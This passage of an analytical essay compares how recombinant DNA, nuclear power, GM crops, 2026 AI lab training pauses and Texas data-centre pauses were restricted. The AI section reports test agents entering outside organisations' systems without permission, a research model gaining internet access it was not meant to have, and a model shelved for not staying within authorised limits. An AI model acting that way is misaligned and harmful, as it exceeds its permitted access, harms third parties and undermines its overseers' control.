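The policy has large gaps as a defence. It does not ban privately funded research, which would require a new law, and an American funding rule has limited force in other countries. It also does not cover purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a country or institution on a list of concern is involved. A company like the one that paid for the horsepox synthesis could still fund similar work, although an institution that also receives federal money would have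 to report it.

The burden on research is easier to see. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* states that projects already identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until the agency writes its own rules. Agencies have 180 days, until January 2027, to write them. The suspension began with a presidential order in May 2025, so some work could be idle for twenty months, longer than the pause on H5N1 research. The policy exempts work to develop essential medical products, but a scientist studying how a virus escapes a vaccine may not know beforehand whether an experiment counts as defence or as a forbidden enhancement.

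### The result of the bet

Covid-19 killed far more than a million people, but Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have meant Pinker won, but the two men immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

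The evidence on the virus's origin never became conclusive. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explains that he and Rees eventually agreed to settle their bet by a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which had a fixed criterion and deadline. Pinker won on those terms, but accepted that this did not resolve the scientific question. Ridley, who believes the virus came from a laboratory, thinks Rees deserved to win. In 2025 the American Central Intelligence Agency judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence, while a World Health Organization advisory group said the available evidence favoured an animal origin but that it could not exclude a laboratory leak.

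Even a clear result would have shown little about whether attack was outrunning defence. If the yearly chance of a man-made disaster on this scale had been 5 per cent, an alarming figure, Pinker would still have had about an 81 per cent chance of winning over the four years after he took the bet. And if Rees had won because of a laboratory leak, that would have been evidence about careless research rather than about the loners with biological weapons whom he feared.

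### Safety and speed

The origin of Covid-19 matters more for the pace of research than for safety. Rees and Pinker favour stronger security and independent monitoring of laboratories that study lethal viruses, whatever caused the pandemic. But they warn that proof of a leak could turn people against science and lead to "crippling, overbroad regulation" that delays new treatments. Suspicion of a leak may be enough to have the same effect, as President Trump, who ordered the new American restrictions, had long maintained that the virus came from a laboratory.

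If attackers gain the advantage, progress will not necessarily slow. Covid-19 closed laboratories and interrupted clinical trials, but it brought messenger RNA vaccines into mass use years earlier than most people had expected. AI research continued almost without interruption. A deadlier epidemic could do lasting damage if it killed enough skilled people or stopped the supply of chips and electricity. After a less severe one, the public would probably demand restrictions on biology first. These would hardly affect the computers and programmers needed for an intelligence explosion, unless investigators found that AI had helped the attacker.

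Successful defence would not guarantee faster progress either. Better screening and earlier warnings could make biotechnology much safer while a new drug still took ten years to reach patients. Mirror bacteria are the clearest case in which safety could improve without a change in the pace of progress, since a complete and permanent ban on making them would remove a possible catastrophe and preserve almost every expected medical benefit of mirror molecules.

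## Whether accidents and rules have slowed technologies in practice

Scientists' restraint over mirror bacteria is too recent to show whether such promises last. Recombinant DNA, nuclear power and genetically modified crops have longer histories, and AI became a fourth case in 2026. The cases can be compared by what harm people saw or feared, who acted, how long the restriction lasted, and what effect it had. A restriction can hold back capability (what scientists and engineers know how to do), or it can hold back only use (how widely people adopt the results). Only limits on capability bear directly on the forecast of a singularity.

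### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1974 many laboratories could join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. That July, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses.

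Researchers apparently kept to the pause until February 1975, when about 140 of them met at Asilomar, California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous. These precautions included sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, still held up the riskier experiments for about seven months. Members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

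No one has ever traced an illness to recombinant DNA experiments. In a test published in 1979, government researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. The NIH had begun to relax its rules for this research in late 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed no advance approval.

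The rules changed how laboratories tried to make human insulin. As Stephen Hall recounts in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), American researchers who wanted to work with the natural human gene needed the strictest level of containment. In 1978 a Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert took its samples to a British military laboratory with suitable facilities, but the work there failed because the samples were contaminated with rat DNA. Genentech, a young company, faced looser restrictions because it assembled the gene from chemicals, and it made human insulin first. American regulators approved its insulin in 1982, eight years after Berg's letter. The rules perhaps delayed some laboratories by a year or two. They may also have saved time, since scientists who had already restrained themselves could argue more easily against a law.

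### Nuclear power and its construction costs

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow's main example, released little radiation, and most studies have found no effect on health. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about thirty workers and firefighters within months and contaminated large parts of Ukraine and Belarus. The meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 drove more than 100,000 people from their homes.

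The American slowdown in reactor orders began before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the oil crisis, borrowing had become expensive, and construction costs were climbing steeply. Charles Komanoff calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the inflation-adjusted cost of a reactor per kilowatt of capacity rose by 142 per cent between plants completed in 1971 and those completed in 1978.

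*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, reports overnight costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant had been built in one night. Among American reactors begun from 1967 and completed before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the cost rose from roughly $600–900 per kilowatt to about $1,800–2,500, in 2010 dollars. Reactors still under construction in 1979 eventually cost between $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt.

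The accident therefore made an existing problem worse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new full-power licence for more than a year and demanded changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. Such changes are especially expensive halfway through construction. If a utility has already borrowed $2 billion at 10 per cent, each year of delay costs it $200 million in interest alone.

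Researchers still disagree about how much of the increase regulation explains. Komanoff attributed a large part of it to regulation, but he thought regulators were responding more to the industry's growth than to any one accident. If a country builds ten times as many reactors, each has to be ten times safer to keep the expected number of accidents the same. On this account, the fear of harm slowed the technology before the harm occurred. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers. The cost of the reinforced building around the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

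Those categories aren't enough to settle the dispute. If a supervisor waits three days for an inspector to approve a weld, the supervisor's pay counts as a labour cost, even though a rule caused the wait. Bad management can also make the same rule far more expensive to follow, for example when builders start work before the engineers have finished the design.

Other countries reacted differently to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. France completed most of its reactors after it, because the state-owned utility ordered standard designs in large batches and the country had little coal or oil. South Korea's construction costs even fell, according to Lovering and her colleagues. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in a 2017 reply that overnight costs, the measure behind those figures, leave out the added expense of slow construction. Other critics doubted the Korean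 data because it came from the industry. Even if these objections are right, the accident did not stop French and Korean utilities from building reactors.

In the United States, nuclear power generation kept growing long after utilities stopped ordering reactors. Nuclear plants generated about three times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1979, because utilities finished many of the reactors they had begun and ran them for more of the year. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was an exception. Its owner spent about $6 billion on it, but the county government decided in 1983 that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in an emergency plan. The reactor never entered commercial service.

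Thirty years without new orders left the American nuclear industry less able to build reactors, because many of the people who knew how had retired and their suppliers had closed. The two reactors that opened at Vogtle, in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024 were the first that an American utility had both ordered and completed since the 1970s. They were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

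### Modified crops in Europe

European governments restricted genetically modified crops although no injuries from them had been confirmed, but the public had recently lost trust in those governments on food safety. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably died from eating beef infected with "mad cow" disease. American genetically modified soya reached European ports later that year.

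The European Union approved no new genetically modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. Several national governments announced in 1999 that they would block approvals until the rules were stricter, though no law imposed a moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had been unjustified. By then approvals had resumed, but farmers still planted modified crops on very little land. Only one modified crop, a maize that resists insects, grows commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban crops it had already approved, and seventeen countries and four regions did so.

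European livestock farmers were largely exempt from the restriction on genetically modified crops. The EU imports roughly thirty million tonnes of soya a year, mostly from modified plants, and turns most of it into animal feed. Shoppers avoid products labelled as modified, but the rules do not require a label on meat from animals fed modified soya. The restriction therefore applied to uses of the technology that people noticed and could refuse at little loss to themselves.

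It also damaged European research. Applications to run field trials fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe. The rest of the world kept planting modified crops, and by 2019 was growing them on about 190 million hectares, more than five times the area of Germany. But some of Europe's caution spread through trade. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize during a food shortage, partly because it was concerned about its exports to Europe.

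In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that the strict rules for genetically modified crops also cover plants altered by gene editing, a newer method that can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. European negotiators did not provisionally agree to relax the rules for many of these plants until December 2025.

### Pauses at the AI laboratories in 2026

AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission in 2026. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nobody has reported a death or injury, but the intrusions did actual harm, whereas the scientists at Asilomar had seen none.

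The companies themselves acted first. Axios (August 2026) reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI (September 2026) said in "Path to Astra" that its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (August 2026) announced in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

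OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, the company tested its defences and repaired the weaknesses it found. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

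OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. It abandoned the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). But within about two months, by late November, the company had released the next version, Astra 6.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

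The longest laboratory delay came without an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait fourteen days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

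Amodei regards the six-week pause in pretraining as a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The pause is only partial, because smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees will follow. If these transfers are permanent, they could slow progress for longer than the pause itself. Amodei says he will extend the pause if security is not good enough by January.

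Outsiders cannot independently check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that the company released new versions of two models on 9 November. The critic still believes the company postponed something, because it had disclosed a delay to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

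### The Texas data-centre pauses

Texas restricted the data centres that run AI. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre waiting to connect to the grid, and approvals stopped. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reports that more than 1,800 projects, most of them data centres, were in the queue and had asked for over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Abbott acted amid a public backlash, but he cited some operators' failure to answer a survey about their water and power use, not fear of AI itself.

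On 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, a pause that lasted eight weeks. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the audit as complete, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that ERCOT had only finished gathering information about effects on local communities. The pause on grid connections had lasted almost four months by 28 November, with no public sign that anyone had lifted it. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the regulator planned to discuss them a week later.

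The effect on computing is smaller than the size of the queue would imply, because companies often apply for connections they may never use. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with 302 gigawatts of demand, from its first group study. The 204 projects it placed in the top tier would still draw a combined 66 gigawatts, almost three-quarters of the state's record demand. The pause did not close the 335 data centres that Cobler counted in operation, so it could limit AI research only by delaying new ones.

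That may happen on a larger scale in 2027. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election and takes office in January, promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers write stricter rules.

### Acceleration in spite of the pauses

Other events of 2026 made restraint harder to enforce. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (February 2026), in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could therefore reverse its choice to delay in November and cite its public policy as the reason.

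The federal government has not required a slowdown either. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, "'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...", September 2026). Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press ("Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution", September 2026). The Indian Express lists Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, among the others who rejected Amodei's call to slow down.

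ETV Bharat notes that when Amodei made his appeal, METR was collecting the data for its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, which it does not, at METR's rate Anthropic would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 1.7 years (1.9 × 46/52). To return to its old pace, it would have to stop completely for about twenty-five weeks of every year.

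Few of the people calling for restraint want a pause in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to write speed limits into law. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how far superintelligent systems may surpass people, but insists that companies must keep building smarter AI.

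The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks both the delay and the proposals are far too small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland thinks this probably requires an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research immediately, to gain time and show that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it can if negotiations fail. His argument fits the history of modified crops, which other countries kept developing while Europe refused to plant them.

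### Why some restrictions lasted

The table treats the laboratory pauses and the Texas pauses separately, because different people imposed them for different reasons.

| Case | Harm seen or feared | Who acted | How long it lasted | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Feared new diseases | Scientists, then their main funder | Pause of 7 months; strictest rules for about 2½ years | Some work delayed or rerouted | No products yet |
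| Nuclear power, United States | One meltdown at home, worse accidents abroad | Regulators, utilities, local governments | About 30 years without a new order | Construction skills declined | Output tripled by 2000 |
| Modified crops, EU | Feared harm to health and nature | Governments, retailers, shoppers | Approvals: 5½ years; little planting for over 25 | European research shrank; work continued elsewhere | Very little grown; large imports for feed |
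| AI laboratories, 2026 | Agents entered outside systems | The companies | From 11 days to at least 6 weeks | Fast progress continued | One model shelved; others released |
| Texas data centres, 2026 | Strain on power, water and communities | The governor and state agencies | Permits: 8 weeks; grid: almost 4 months by 28 November | No measured effect yet | New projects delayed; existing sites still running |

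Restrictions lasted longest where developers needed permission from outsiders for every new project. A reactor needed a federal licence, local cooperation and willing lenders, and the lack of any one could stop it. A project with an 80 per cent chance of getting each of five approvals has only a 33 per cent chance of getting them all. The scientists at Asilomar had imposed the limits on themselves, wanted to get back to work, and strongly influenced the judgement of when the danger was small enough to do so. AI companies are in much the same position as those scientists. In 2026 the grid pause in Texas, which the companies did not control, outlasted both of OpenAI's self-imposed training pauses.

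Outsiders can refuse permission only for things they know about. Nobody can hide a reactor or a field of maize for long, but a company can train a model and use it in its own research without telling anyone. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must report. Data centres are as visible as reactors, so a government trying to slow AI would probably find it easier to restrict them and their electricity supply than to restrict research.

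A restriction also lasts longer when its supporters lose little from it. Europeans had plenty of food without genetically modified crops, and they made an exception for the imported animal feed they needed. A leading AI company that pauses alone loses some of its lead to rivals, so self-imposed pauses will probably be short unless competitors pause too.

Evidence can end a restriction if the objection is about something that experiments can test. Years of safe work persuaded most biologists that ordinary recombinant DNA experiments were not especially dangerous. Reassuring studies did much less to reduce opposition to modified crops, because many opponents also disliked large seed companies and industrial farming. OpenAI could restart training after repairing its defences, but better security would not satisfy Texans who object to a data centre's noise or water use. Local opposition, which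 began for reasons that have little to do with a singularity, could therefore outlast the alarm over the agents.

The effect of a restriction also depends on how long it lasts relative to the pace of the technology. Seven months was a short interruption in the eight years between Berg's letter and the approval of insulin. In an industry where the leaders are a few months apart, a pause of the same length could determine which company is ahead. It would hold back the whole field only if every leading company stopped.

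The four cases can disprove universal claims. Asilomar shows that fear does not always produce a lasting restriction, and the case of European farming shows that a rich region can refuse a profitable technology for decades. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often harm slows progress. Even if they were a random sample and all four technologies had slowed down, the true share that slow down could be as low as 47 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

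These four technologies are well known because people restricted them or tried to, so they make restriction look more common than it is. The AI case is also less than a year old, which makes it hard to judge. After one year, the moratorium on modified crops would have looked like a temporary dispute. A fairer test would choose technologies by the harm they did, whatever happened to them afterwards. Cars would rank near the top because they kill more than a million people a year, yet engineers have never stopped improving them.
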